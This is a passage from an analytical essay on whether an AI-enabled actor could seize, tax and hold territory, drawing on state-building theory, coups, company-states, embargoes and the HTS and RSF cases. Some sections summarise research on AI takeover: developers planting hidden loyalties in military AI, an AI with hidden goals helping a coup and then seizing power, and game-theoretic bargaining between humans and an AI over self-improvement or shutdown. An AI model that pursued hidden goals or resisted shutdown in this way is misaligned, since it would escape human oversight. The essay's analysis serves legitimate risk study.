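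AI could weaken each of these ties. If it produced most of a country's output, the government could fund itself by taxing AI profits. Automated police would have no relatives in a crowd, so they would lack one reason human officers have to refuse orders. AI systems might draft and interpret laws too complex for citizens to use in their own defence.

Rulers could come to need people less without anyone planning it. Governments would adopt AI because their rivals had, because it cost less than officials, and because software does not take bribes or build a personal following. The result might look like good government, with less crime and higher revenue. Elections could continue while citizens lost most of their other ways to pressure the people they elected.

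*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a more extreme outcome, which it presents as an unlikely catastrophe, not a forecast. A feudal lord treated his peasants badly, but he needed them to grow his food, and he needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith to run his estate. Someone who owned enough capable robots might need none of these people.

Carvalho gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars, pays corporate, income and payroll taxes, and spends the proceeds on food, clothing and household help. If it converted the factory to make robots that grow its food and do its housework, it would no longer sell or buy much, so the government would have few transactions to tax.

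This is also a problem for rulers, who would have to own the machines or bargain with the people who did. Carvalho expects that governments losing income tax would need to make a deal with the AI companies, which would gain influence over government spending. Governments might therefore still bargain over taxes, but with a few companies instead of millions of taxpayers.

Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, in which AI profits supply the government's revenue, seems more likely for a long time to come than one in which families are self-sufficient. Even a very rich household would have trouble making its own advanced chips. As long as the owners of machines have to trade with each other, a government has something to tax.

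Carvalho fears that an elite that no longer needed the rest of the population would stop paying for schools, health care or a basic income, and might eventually leave people to die. In Thompson's model, a superintelligent ruler's restraint also depends on people producing something the ruler wants.

However, automation could give victors less reason to kill or expel a conquered population. Gartzke (2019), in *Blood and robots*, a theoretical article on how automation changes the politics of war, notes that victors have sometimes done this partly to stop the population from raising another army. That threat would be smaller if military power came from factories instead of people, though victors might still want the land.

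These arguments concern incentives, which governments do not always follow. Governments already spend heavily on people who will never work or fight again, such as pensioners. But pensioners can vote and their children pay taxes, so this spending is only weak evidence of how a government would treat a whole population it did not need.

### Living on oil

States funded by oil rents are the closest existing comparison. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no taxes participate less in politics, and the government can use its wealth to keep the army and leading families loyal.

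In von Knebel's account, how strongly asset owners resist democracy also depends on whether they can move their wealth abroad. Owners of factories and savings can move theirs if taxes rise too far, which gives them less to fear from letting poorer people vote. Owners of oil wells can't, so they have more reason to resist democracy. Oil economies that have tried democracy are also more likely to return to authoritarian rule. Researchers disagree about whether computing power will resemble oil in this respect.

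The comparison with the Gulf monarchies is somewhat reassuring about welfare, because they provide their citizens with services to consolidate their own power. Von Knebel suggests that such autocracies might be the most stable, since they would have popular support.

Oil states, however, have always relied on human guards and officials. Their rulers need less from taxpayers but still have reason to fear a mutiny or a riot, which may be why they share some of the oil money. A ruler with automated police would have less to fear from either.

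AI income might also be harder to keep than oil income. An oil field can produce for decades, whereas computers soon become outdated and customers can switch to a better model. A ruler relying on AI income would need a steady supply of new chips, and people or machines to install them.

### Capturing a state that already exists

A small group might avoid most of the cycle by taking over a working government. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that AI could allow a few people, or even one, to do this in an established democracy. It assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at strategy, weapons design and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The robots in Ukraine are far from able to replace soldiers fully.

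The paper's main concern is that machines would leave no one able to refuse orders. A coup today needs soldiers to cooperate, and in mature democracies they rarely do, partly because each expects the others to stay loyal to the constitution. If military systems obeyed one person, that person would not have to persuade anyone to take part.

Forethought describes three ways this could happen. A head of state might openly insist that military AI follow his orders. A developer might build in a hidden loyalty that inspectors fail to find. Or a few executives or officials might keep the most capable systems to themselves and gain a large advantage over everyone who could stop them. The army would not have to be fully automated, because some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

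Such a group would immediately gain what Tilly's lord and his successors took generations to build, including tax records, courts, police and a population used to paying taxes. So the slow growth of European states is not evidence that capturing an existing state would be slow. Africa's many coups after independence show that a few people can take over a government quickly but may add little to the state's capacity.

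The captors would still have to keep the institutions working. Officials might resign, and people who had paid taxes because they thought the government was legitimate might start hiding their income. Forethought expects strikes and civil disobedience to have little effect because AI workers could replace the strikers. Replacing them would take much more automation than replacing a few battalions. AI would have to be able to run power stations, hospitals and ports almost immediately, or the captors would need to make concessions in the meantime.

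Rulers might also lose control of their own AI systems. Forethought warns that an AI system with hidden goals could help with a coup and later seize power itself. If the ruler had already replaced human supporters with AI, nobody would be in a position to object.

Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and require the AI to refuse illegal orders. The last requirement is difficult to specify because, in a constitutional crisis, two authorities may give contradictory orders and each claim its own is lawful.

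### The people behind the machines

Armies have often expected technology to replace more people than it did. Ferguson, a US Army officer and historian, recalls in *Ghost in the Machine* (2025) that newspapers were predicting "push-button warfare" in the late 1940s. In 2017 a British intelligence analyst forecast that the American military would have more combat robots than human soldiers by 2025. In 2024 the military had about 1.28 million people on active duty, while a major Pentagon drone programme was aiming for tens of thousands of machines.

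Occupation is the more relevant case for a ruler. Many Americans hoped that new technology would make large forces unnecessary in Iraq and Afghanistan, but the United States ended up with more than 100,000 troops in each country. Those wars predate today's AI, so they are better evidence of people's tendency to overestimate new technology than of what machines can do now.

Ferguson argues that evenly matched countries fighting for survival will always need large numbers of people. Once each side can counter the other's machines, people have to hold or attack the defences. But a ruler facing lightly armed subjects might need far fewer people, at least until a strong neighbour attacked.

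Even then, the ruler would rely on engineers, operators, factory workers and supply staff, and his enemies would know to target them. In 2024, according to Ferguson, American and German intelligence agencies foiled a Russian plot to kill the head of a German arms company that supplied Ukraine.

Gartzke reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. War settles disputes partly by making one side unwilling to suffer more, and losing robots may not cause enough suffering to do that. Bombing wrecked Saddam Hussein's palaces in 1991, for example, but did not make him leave Kuwait. People who can't beat a ruler's machines may therefore refuse to submit and may instead attack his officials, suppliers or supporters.

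But Gartzke also gives a reason to expect machines to help rulers. He thinks the labour cost of occupation helped end European colonialism, since heavy bombers and submarines are little use for controlling crowds. Cheap ground robots that could patrol streets might make occupation affordable again, and a government could use the same robots at home. He also thinks democracy exists partly because governing by consent has cost less than coercing a large population. This part of his argument is speculative, and Ukraine's use of robots has not yet tested it.

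A ruler who needs fewer people still depends on the ones he keeps. Suppose he replaces 100,000 soldiers, each paid 10,000 a year, with machines and 2,000 technicians. He can pay each technician 100,000 and still cut his wage bill from 1 billion to 200 million. He can also watch 2,000 people more closely than 100,000. But if 200 technicians leave, he loses a tenth of his technical staff, while 200 deserters would have been only 0.2 percent of his army.

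Suppliers could also refuse. A chip maker could stop deliveries, and engineers could decline to adapt a system for use against civilians. Refusal would have the most effect before the ruler had what he needed, and it would have little effect if a competitor was willing to replace whoever refused. Engineers might not refuse, since a ruler who employed only a few could pay them very well. AI might eventually do their work, which would also remove the people most likely to notice and report a hidden loyalty in the system.

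### Rule without bargaining

Another objection is that a ruler who never had to bargain might control a territory without building a durable state, if Tilly is right that bargaining left Europe with courts, credit and consent.

Representative assemblies restrained rulers and kept taxpayers paying. Onorato and colleagues explain that lenders may also be more willing to lend if an assembly supervises spending, because they have more reason to expect repayment. A ruler with good machines and plenty of income might manage without these advantages for years. But he would miss them after a defeat or a collapse in revenue, when he had to ask for money or patience from people who had no reason to trust him.

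Kuwait's wealth did not protect it from Iraq, which conquered it in 1990. Kuwait recovered its independence only because a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out. This is imperfect evidence for the objection, however, because Kuwait was much smaller than Iraq and a stronger parliament would not have stopped the invasion.

There is also evidence against the objection. Bargaining with the wrong people can ruin a state, as it did in Poland, where any noble in the assembly could block a tax. The Gulf monarchies have lasted for decades without relying on their citizens' taxes. Some armies that owed nothing to their own populations, like the foreign-supplied ones that worried Tilly, were also able to keep power. The objection is more convincing as a claim about how governments cope with shocks than as a claim that they must fall.

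For automated administration to prove the objection wrong, it would have to supply what rulers used to get by bargaining.

| What bargaining provided | What automated administration would need instead |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of what people own and earn | Accurate records that do not depend on people's honesty |
| Willing payment of taxes | Cheap enforcement, or income from assets that few people run |
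| Loans in an emergency | Large reserves, or a believable promise to repay |
| Warnings that a policy is failing | Reliable information from people who are afraid to complain |
| Rules that outlast a ruler | A settled succession, and systems that nobody can quietly take over |

AI has made most progress with the first of these, as the property valuations in Dakar showed. Its value for enforcement is less certain.

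Credit is harder still. A ruler could reassure lenders by giving control of repayments to software he could not override, but he would then have accepted a limit on his power in return for money, which is the sort of bargain the objection says he needs. If he could override the software, lenders would have little reason to trust it. He could avoid borrowing by saving enough in good years, as an oil state can, but only until a crisis outlasted his reserves.

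A less obvious difficulty is that rulers rely on people to warn them of problems. Central planners in the Soviet Union could not process all the information they needed, and von Knebel expects AI to help autocrats with this. AI could certainly process more reports, but the reports might still be wrong. An official who fears losing his post will hide a bad harvest from a computer as readily as from a minister. Cameras and sensors could detect a bad harvest directly, but they would be less useful for finding out whether people planned to leave or had stopped believing what the government told them.

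Unlike a human ruler, an AI-controlled actor would not grow old, and if it ran the administration itself, it would not have to worry about officials trying to take its place. But until robots could also run its power stations and make its parts, the people who did that work would have bargaining power.

In a real case, the best evidence would come from people refusing to cooperate. If operators went on strike, a unit disobeyed or a supplier stopped deliveries, observers could see whether the actor carried on, found replacements or made concessions. They could also check whether spending on schools and health care fell as the actor's income from machines rose. A smaller army doesn't show that the actor needs fewer people if contractors and engineers have taken over the work. An absence of protest is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect either consent or effective surveillance. Regular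 elections can mislead too, because a government may keep holding them when it no longer needs anything from voters.

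## Whether other states let the actor stay

An actor that could take land, tax it at a profit and run it with few people might still lose it because other governments wouldn't tolerate its control. Since 1945, states have seldom let anyone absorb a whole country, but they have let many small seizures stand and have tolerated unrecognized rulers for years. An actor using AI would therefore have the best chance of staying if it seized a small territory or took over an existing government. It would be most vulnerable to pressure from other states if it depended on foreign chips, parts and banks.

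### Legitimacy as backing

Tilly borrowed the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe's definition of legitimacy as the probability that other authorities will act to confirm an authority's decisions. Stinchcombe thought legitimacy depended rather little on abstract principle or the consent of the governed. Suppose a new ruler fines a merchant, who flees abroad with his money. The ruler can enforce the fine if the neighbouring government sends the merchant back and a foreign bank freezes his account, but the fine has little effect outside the territory if they ignore the ruler's request.

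This kind of legitimacy is broader than recognition, since the other authorities can include banks, courts and army commanders as well as foreign governments. Tilly added that these authorities are much more likely to back someone who controls substantial force, partly because they fear retaliation and partly to keep their environment stable. Force can therefore win some acceptance by itself. Early modern rulers commissioned private ships to attack their enemies. When the war ended, many of the crews carried on much as before but without royal backing, which made them pirates.

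A ruler can also survive for a long time with very little foreign backing. The Taliban captured Kabul in August 2021 and have governed Afghanistan since, although no state formally recognized them until Russia did in 2025. Without recognition, they lost access to about $7 billion of the Afghan central bank's reserves, which the United States froze.

### Conquest since 1945

In *The Return of Conquest?* (2022), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses "state death" to mean a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. Between 1816 and 1945, a state died every three years on average, although the world had only about a third as many states as it has now. About a quarter of all states died violently in that period.

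Formal ties with the great powers gave states some protection. Britain signed treaties with Indian states such as Sindh and Punjab, whose leaders often took the treaties as recognition, but it never opened diplomatic missions there and later conquered them. Fazal found that trade agreements protected African and Asian states less well than embassies and consulates protected states elsewhere. A new ruler with foreign customers but no foreign embassies might be similarly vulnerable.

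After 1945 the conquest of whole states became rare. Exceptions include North Vietnam's takeover of South Vietnam in 1975 and Iraq's brief occupation of Kuwait in 1990. Most governments that invaded a country replaced its leaders and left its borders alone, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956. *The Territorial Integrity Norm* (Zacher, 2001) described a marked decline in forcible border changes over the previous half-century.

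Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to take part of a state remained far more common than earlier studies had reported. Before 1945, attackers often started a war and then tried to occupy a large area. Now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war, a strategy Altman calls the fait accompli. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison. His data now include 175 attempts between 1918 and 2024, or about 1.6 a year, according to New Books Network's summary of his 2026 book, *Taking Territory*.

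More recent events fit this pattern. Israel seized land from Syria after the Assad government fell in December 2024. *Contemplating Conquest*, by Cavari, Efrat and Yair, reports that Israelis were more willing to support military control of that land than settlement or annexation. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) reports that the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted eight conflicts between states in 2025, twice as many as the year before and the most since its data begin in 1946. But states fight about many things besides land, so this count is only indirect evidence about conquest.

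Fazal and Altman disagree about what deters conquest. Fazal mostly credits a norm against taking territory by force, which the United States helped write into the United Nations Charter and which other states have had to enforce. Altman thinks most of the evidence for the norm's effect does not hold up in his data, and that states mainly avoid seizures likely to start a war. On Altman's account, an actor that could take land without starting a war would often get to keep it, while Fazal's account would give other governments reason to punish even a bloodless seizure.

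Using machines could raise or lower the risk of war. Robots that occupied an empty island without killing anyone might provoke a weaker response than an invasion would. But the owner could also destroy the robots without killing anyone, which would make fighting back easier. Land with few people yields little tax, so a seizure of the kind Altman describes would do little to start the extraction-coercion cycle, though it might suit an AI-controlled actor that only wanted a secure site.

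Other states also treat powerful conquerors differently from weaker ones. A coalition expelled Iraq from Kuwait, but no coalition has fought to expel Russia from Ukraine, because Russia is much stronger and has nuclear weapons. Fazal warned in 2022 that accepting a limited conquest might do more lasting damage to the norm against conquest than rejecting a large one. By 2025, in *Conquests Are Back*, she thought it was crumbling.

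Recognition has become part of the bargaining over Ukraine. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026), citing The Economist, outlines an American plan that would ease sanctions on Russia and partly restore its ties with the West. Meduza's *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026) cites a Ukrainian source who told The Telegraph in November that Ukraine had rejected an American proposal to redraw the two regions' borders so that Russia could claim to have captured both. The source said Ukraine would never recognize Russia's control of the land it occupies. *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War* (O'Mahoney, 2024) finds that wars increasingly end with one side holding territory and other states often refusing to accept the outcome as legal.

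### Companies that ruled

Private companies have governed large populations with the permission of states. The English East India Company is the clearest case of a company running the extraction-coercion cycle. In 1765, after the Company's army had won the battle of Buxar, the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenues of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company took over an existing tax system and at first left much of the work to Indian officials. It then used the revenue to pay for an army of mostly Indian soldiers that conquered much of the rest of the subcontinent.

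The Company was a poor example of a stationary bandit, because it went on collecting revenue in Bengal while a famine killed a large part of the population in 1769 and 1770. By 1772 it was nearly bankrupt and had to ask the British government for a loan. Parliament lent the money but began to regulate how the Company governed, and in 1784 it set up a board to supervise the Company. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the Company's territories.

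The Hudson's Bay Company, which received its royal charter in 1670, had a much easier task. The spring 2026 New Atlantis essay *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State* describes how the company raised militias, enforced laws and negotiated with Indigenous peoples across a vast part of North America. But it earned its money from the fur trade, so it did not need to tax the inhabitants. It gave up its territory in 1869 and 1870 in return for £300,000 and some of the land, and continued as a business.

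*Outsourcing Empire*, by Andrew Phillips and Jason Sharman (2020), explains these "company-states" as a way for European rulers with large ambitions and little money to expand overseas. Investors supplied the capital, and the companies received trading monopolies and the power to wage war and govern. They did best where they could keep the cost of fighting from consuming their profits. As European states grew stronger, they needed companies less to govern for them, and people came to think that public power and private business should be separate.

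A government today might still use an AI company this way if the company could do something the government could not, such as policing a remote region with robots. The government would have more control over the company than a king had over merchants a six-month voyage away, because instructions now arrive at once and the company's offices, bank accounts and many of its data centres are likely to be inside the country. Parliament never had to defeat the East India Company's army, because the directors and the charter were in London. A company that wanted to rule independently would first need to move its essential people and equipment out of its home government's reach, which would be hard to do unnoticed.

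### Recognition without capacity

A charter gives a company some backing before it has shown that it can govern. States can also receive backing early, and their control at home may never match their standing abroad. Jackson and Rosberg described such governments in Africa. *Statehood Without Capacity* (Spruk 2026) offers a model of why the gap lasts.

Spruk treats recognition and capacity as two stocks that can grow at different rates. Recognition capital, *R*, is the diplomatic acceptance and symbolic support that a project of statehood has built up. Capacity capital, *K*, is its accumulated ability to control force, tax, administer and enforce the law. The gap between them is

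*G* = *R* − *ψK*,

where *ψ* puts the two on the same scale. Spruk calls the condition "nominal statehood" when *R* is high enough for diplomats to take the claim to statehood seriously, but *K* is too low for the state to sustain itself.

Foreign governments and international organizations provide recognition, and their reasons may have little to do with how well anyone governs. But capacity depends on leaders at home, who have to give up private armies and sources of income to build it. In Spruk's model, two elite groups choose whether to unite, and either can block union.

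Suppose two groups would each earn 10 a year in a united government and 7 by running their own areas, so both prefer to unite. Now suppose foreign donors pay each group 4 a year to keep services running while the country is divided, and would stop once a united government could pay for itself. Each group now gets 11 a year by staying apart, so neither wants to unite, even though the country produces 6 less than it would if united. Donors can cause this without intending to, just by making division bearable.

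Spruk's main case is Palestine, which has had strong diplomatic support but divided authority and a dependence on outside money. The case fits the model's assumptions, but the effects of Palestinian leaders' incentives are hard to separate from those of Israel's occupation, which limits what any Palestinian government can tax or police.

In this model, AI could help or hinder unification. A faction with much better machines might overpower the other and remove its veto. But if both factions had good software, each might find it cheaper to run its own area, which would give them even less reason to unite. Foreign backers who wanted minerals or a military base might also recognize an AI-enabled actor long before it could govern, which would reduce the pressure on it to learn how.

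An actor that starts with machines and money is more likely to have the opposite problem, the capacity to govern without recognition from other states. Somaliland has governed itself since the 1990s with hardly any recognition, which suggests that other states may leave an unrecognized government alone if it threatens nobody. But such a government has trouble borrowing and buying weapons openly, and an actor that means to keep expanding can't count on being left alone.

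### Chips, parts and banks

Other governments may not need to invade if they can cut off the actor's supplies. This would hurt the actor sooner if it needs a steady supply than if it can live off a stockpile.

| Supply | Who could cut it off | When the loss would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite links and rented computing | The companies that provide them | At once |
| Electricity and fuel | Neighbours, or anyone able to hit a power station | At once, or when reserves run out |
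| Money held abroad | Banks, exchanges and central banks | When the next wages or invoices fall due |
| Drones and spare parts | Makers of motors, batteries and electronics | Within weeks or months of heavy fighting |
| Advanced chips | A few manufacturers and the governments that license exports | Over several years |

An actor that loses 5 percent of its drones each week and can't replace them has half left after about three months. If 10 percent of its chips fail each year, it still has half of them after six and a half years, so a chip embargo looks much less dangerous than a drone embargo. But the actor also has to keep up with its rivals. If their computing power doubles every year, the actor's computing power relative to theirs falls to 45 percent of its original level in the first year.

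The best reason to doubt that embargoes would stop a determined actor is that goods still get past them. Russia has kept getting Western electronics for its weapons through third countries since 2022. One patron with factories and a shared border can supply much of what other states agree to withhold. Each government also has reason to leave enforcement to the others, especially if it sells to the actor or fears the actor's drones.

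Rivals would have AI as well, and most of them would start with more of everything else. If an actor's software made each of its machines twice as effective as its opponents' machines, but they had twenty times as many, the actor would have only a tenth of their strength. The peoples Cortés attacked could not quickly buy horses or steel armour, but a modern government can buy drones and AI services from several suppliers and use the AI to trace the actor's purchases and payments.

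A government that started with its own power stations, weapons factories and nuclear arsenal would be much harder to weaken by cutting off its supplies. A company or an armed group that captured such a government would gain the same protection. If the government kept its seat in international organizations and its access to banks, other states might also find it easier to deal with the new rulers than to isolate them.

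### Weak states and strong ones

The New Atlantis predicts that cheap drones and AI will have opposite effects on weak and strong states. It cites two attacks from June 2025. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in cargo trucks and struck bombers as far away as Siberia, using AI trained to recognize the aircraft from photographs of one in a museum. Twelve days later, Israel used drones launched from inside Iran to knock out radar and missile sites just before a bombing campaign. These attacks bypassed the distance that large countries had long treated as a defence.

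The essay argues that small groups will be able to do the same to water plants and power substations. Governments in fragile regions could then lose the ability to protect people, and so lose much of their claim to rule. Companies backed by major powers, modeled on the Hudson's Bay Company, might take over, or local warlords with drones and popular support might.

However, states with excellent intelligence services carried out both attacks, and neither state took any ground. The attacks show that distance protects a country less than it used to. Many armed groups now have drones, but these examples don't show that a small group could plan such an attack or govern afterwards.

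The second half of the essay's argument is that states in Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia would respond by tightening control. They would harden their borders, monitor communications for signs of discontent and replace part of their bureaucracy with AI. The essay compares them to the Catholic Church after the Reformation, which lost much of Europe but became more centralized and better organized. It calls the outcome for citizens a technological police state, and presents the scenario as a thought experiment that may never happen.

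If both halves of the argument are right, an actor's chances depend heavily on where it begins. In a weak state, it might face little resistance, at least until it attacked a strong state or sheltered people who did. In a strong state, a faction outside the government would face much closer surveillance, while whoever controlled the government would also control the surveillance system. Strong states might also monitor foreign purchases of drones and computers more closely, so an actor in a weak state would not necessarily escape their attention.

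### Fighting or bargaining with an AI system

Other states might treat an AI-controlled actor differently from any human ruler. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein asks whether AI systems and humans could reach a settlement. He considers AI systems that have roughly human-level power and goals that conflict with people's. Far stronger systems would have little reason to bargain.

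He uses a standard model in which war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Suppose the prize is worth 1, war would destroy a fifth of it, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from fighting, so both sides do better than war under any division that gives each more than 0.4.

Disagreement about the odds can remove every such deal. If each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each wants at least 0.56, and the two demands add up to 1.12, which is more than the whole. Goldstein thinks this disagreement is especially likely with AI, because its abilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war before. People may also refuse to believe that they have to bargain with a machine.

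A rapid change in power is a harder problem, because it can cause war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose the same prize is at stake this year and next. Whoever wins a war now keeps both years' prizes, minus the fifth that the war destroys. People have a 70 percent chance of winning now but only 10 percent next year. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.12 to them. If the AI conceded the entire prize this year, they could count on only 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 next year, for a total of 1.08, which is less than they expect from fighting now. The AI could promise them more next year, but nothing would force it to keep that promise once it was stronger.

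Neighbours who expect an AI-enabled actor to double its force every year have reason to attack early, so visible success could bring an attack sooner. Some concessions create the same problem by themselves, because they change who will be stronger afterwards. A settlement between people and an AI system over whether it may improve itself, or whether people may switch it off, would have this effect.

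Goldstein also worries that such a war might not stay limited. Human enemies have often stopped at rivers, coastlines or borders, and have spared civilians partly to protect their own. An AI system may have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He therefore suggests giving AI systems a physical state of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides have a visible border and territory to lose. He also proposes giving them property and contract rights, so that they gain more from trade and peace.

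A territory would help only if it contained most of what the AI system cared about. Copies running in other countries would be outside the border, and their owners might not know about them. Granting territory could also shift power by giving the system a secure site. Several countries already claim parts of Antarctica, and it has no power stations or factories at any useful scale, so a state there would depend on imports for years. That dependence might keep the peace more than the border would, because people could stop the shipments if the system broke the agreement.

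Goldstein sees civil war in a weak state as another way an AI state could arise, and suggests that other countries commit in advance to intervene against it. But Fazal notes that, under the norm against conquest, outside powers have sometimes prolonged civil wars in weak states instead of taking those states' land. An AI-controlled faction in a long civil war might find foreign sponsors as easily as foreign opponents.

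The best evidence of whether the actor can stay would be how other governments behave when supporting it requires a sacrifice. They might return fugitives to it, release its central bank's reserves or renew an export licence, or find reasons to delay. It would also help to know whether essential parts were still arriving a year into an embargo, and whether a neighbour able to expel the actor had chosen not to. Condemnation by other governments is weak evidence that the actor will lose its territory, since many seizures have outlasted it. Transkei's case shows that an actor recognised by a single patron may still not keep its territory, so such recognition is weak evidence too. A quiet first few months can be misleading, because neighbours may be using the time to prepare.

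## Three actors put through the checks

Two armed groups have recently gone through most of these steps. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group from north-western Syria, ruled most of one province for seven years and then took the capital in December 2024. The Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a Sudanese paramilitary force at war with the army since April 2023, has held far more land but built much less of a government. Both relied on drones, but AI seems to have mattered little to either. No AI-controlled actor has held territory, so the third case is hypothetical.

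In the tables, "setting" means the conditions that pushed the actor towards building a state or let it avoid building one. "Speed" refers to whether each gain provided the resources for the next, and "people" refers to those the actor needed.

### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Setting | An enclave facing a hostile army, after the group had broken with al-Qaeda and its donors |
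| Ground | Most of Idlib province from 2017; Damascus on 8 December 2024 |
| Revenue | An estimated $10–15 million a month from one border crossing by 2021, plus taxes and monopolies |
| Speed | Seven years of preparation, then less than two weeks of conquest |
| People | Paid fighters, drone pilots, officials and allied factions |
| Outside response | Turkish tolerance at first; wide acceptance as Syria's government since |
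| Verdict | Succeeded by capturing an existing state, with almost no help from AI |

HTS grew out of al-Qaeda's Syrian branch. *The Economics of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (Al-Zaraee and Shaar, 2021) describes how HTS replaced its old donors. At first, most of its income came from one-time gains, including at least $149 million in captured goods by early 2018 and at least $94 million from prisoner exchanges. In June 2017 it took Bab al-Hawa, the main crossing into Turkey, from a rival rebel group. That November it set up the Syrian Salvation Government, which had ten ministries. A fuel company linked to HTS received the exclusive right to import fuel from Turkey and made a net profit of $1.67 million in one month of 2019. From August 2019, farmers had to hand over 5 percent of the value of their crops or face prison.

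The income estimate for Bab al-Hawa may be too high. HTS charged $3 to $7 for each ton of goods at its crossings. Even at $7, earning $10 million a month would require more than 1.4 million tons of goods each month, or nearly 300 kilograms for each of the enclave's 5 million residents. Either the crossing had other sources of income or it earned less than estimated.

Even half of the lower estimate would have paid for a large force. HTS fighters earned $100 to $300 a month, compared with about $35 in the factions that Turkey supported, according to Syriac Press' *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham exploits poverty to push them to join its ranks* (2022). At $200 each, $5 million a month covers 25,000 fighters.

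HTS also taxed people directly. Michigan Public (2024) reports that it fingerprinted residents, issued photo IDs, and collected a road tax, income taxes and a 2.5 percent charity tax. It used the money to pay fighters and make drones and other weapons, and saved much of it for later battles. This is recognizably the extraction-coercion cycle, and as with the Eritrean front, it began after the group broke with an outside source of money.

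Scholars disagree about how much of a state this was. Al-Zaraee and Shaar thought the Salvation Government mainly gave legal cover to a takeover of the local economy by HTS commanders, who received confiscated houses as bonuses. A Just Security article written after the victory describes strong institutions that could provide services to civilians. Hindsight may have made the institutions look better, but they also had three more years to develop. In December 2021 HTS opened a military academy, which trained officers and formed one army from the smaller groups HTS had absorbed.

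For years, more revenue did not bring HTS more land. Idlib province is only about 3 percent of Syria, and the group lost part of its territory to a government offensive that began in December 2019. In 2019 and 2020, the government also closed several internal crossings, which a former commander said had earned HTS about $2.3 million a month. HTS had already beaten its strongest local rival in 2017, and it defeated another in 2020, according to Mapping Militants. So it used its income to become the only serious armed force in a small area, rather than to expand in steps, with each gain funding the next.

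HTS then took most of Syria's main cities in less than two weeks. It had been making drones since 2019, in small workshops hidden in houses and garages. Dass (2024), in *Hayat Tahrir al-Sham’s Drone Force*, says that controlling territory gave the group a safe place to develop drones and bring in parts. During the offensive, its drone unit carried out up to 20 strikes a day and killed several senior officers, including the head of military security in Hama. Pilots steered the drones by live video after practising on video games, and Dass does not mention any use of AI.

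*The Drones of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham* (McDonald, 2024) describes the drones as important but secondary, and attributes the speed of the advance mainly to HTS's professional army and the government's weakness. That seems right. At 20 strikes a day, HTS could have carried out only about 250 in the whole offensive, very few against a national army. According to New Lines Magazine's *The Backstory Behind the Fall of Aleppo*, the regiment that was Aleppo's main defence collapsed. Attackers had infiltrated a high-level security meeting in the city and killed an Iranian general and several Syrian officers, and sleeper cells disrupted attempts to organize a second line. Other rebel factions also joined the advance.

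HTS had some foreign help too. McDonald cites a Washington Post report that Ukrainian military intelligence sent about 20 drone specialists and 150 drones. But HTS's drone programme had been running for five years and would probably have produced drones without this help. HTS depended much more on Turkey, which could close the Bab al-Hawa crossing and in 2020 blocked another that HTS was trying to open.

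HTS captured an existing state, so it could take over a foreign ministry and a seat at the United Nations. Its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became president and attended the UN General Assembly in September 2025. *A year between New York visits* (Ali, 2026) reports that he returned a year later. The United States removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism on 24 August 2026 and ended its terrorist designation of HTS, which had by then disbanded, according to Al-Monitor's *US lifts Syria's terror designation after 47 years* (2026). On 1 December, al-Sharaa accepted the credentials of four more ambassadors, according to the state news agency's *Le président al-Charaa accepte les lettres de créance de quatre ambassadeurs* (Shatta, 2026).

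Early evidence suggests that the new government is better at diplomacy than at taxation. Lister (2026), in *Syria Weekly*, lists new contacts with the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Syria in Figures (2025) found that direct taxes had fallen sharply as the tax base eroded, while fees that weigh most on the poor had surged. That decline began under Assad, so it reflects the condition of the state HTS captured more than how HTS has run it. The government's control is also incomplete. Lister records a deadly Islamic State assault in the north-east in the last week of November.

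AI might have let HTS fly more drones with fewer pilots or keep better tax records. It seems less likely that AI would have shortened the years HTS spent defeating rivals and turning their fighters into one army, and that work made the quick victory possible.

### The Rapid Support Forces

| Check | Finding |
|---|---|
| Setting | A collapsing state with gold mines and willing foreign suppliers |
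| Ground | All five state capitals in Darfur after October 2025; Khartoum lost in 2025; retreating in Kordofan in late 2026 |
| Revenue | Perhaps $860 million worth of gold in 2024, a disputed figure, plus loot and levies on trade |
| Speed | Large conquests, but little sign that they paid for later ones |
| People | Commanders and fighters who follow money, many of whom left in 2026 |
| Outside response | Weapons and contractors from abroad; international rejection of its rival government |
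| Verdict | Can take cities but has not built a lasting state; no sign that AI was decisive |

The RSF grew out of the janjaweed, militias that terrorized Darfur in the early 2000s, and is led by Mohammed Dagalo, known as Hemedti. It had a gold business before the war began. A Chatham House report from March 2025 describes how it took over the Jebel Amer gold mine in Darfur and later agreed to give up its rights there for $250 million and exemptions from royalties and taxes. It recaptured the mine when the war began, but mining there has since largely stopped. Its most important mines are now at Songo, near the border with South Sudan.

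UN experts estimated that miners in RSF areas produced about 10 tonnes of gold in 2024, worth $860 million. Chatham House calls this figure "heavily disputed" because production at Jebel Amer had fallen so much. Sudan Tribune's *Sudan accuses RSF of smuggling gold to UAE* (2025) reports that a Sudanese official valued the gold the RSF moved in 2024 and early 2025 at more than $850 million. But the official works for the RSF's enemy, and the figure may repeat the UN estimate. Johnson (2026) reports in *Looted gold and gum arabic are bankrolling Sudan’s war, UN warns* that, according to the UN human rights office, there are no production data for these areas.

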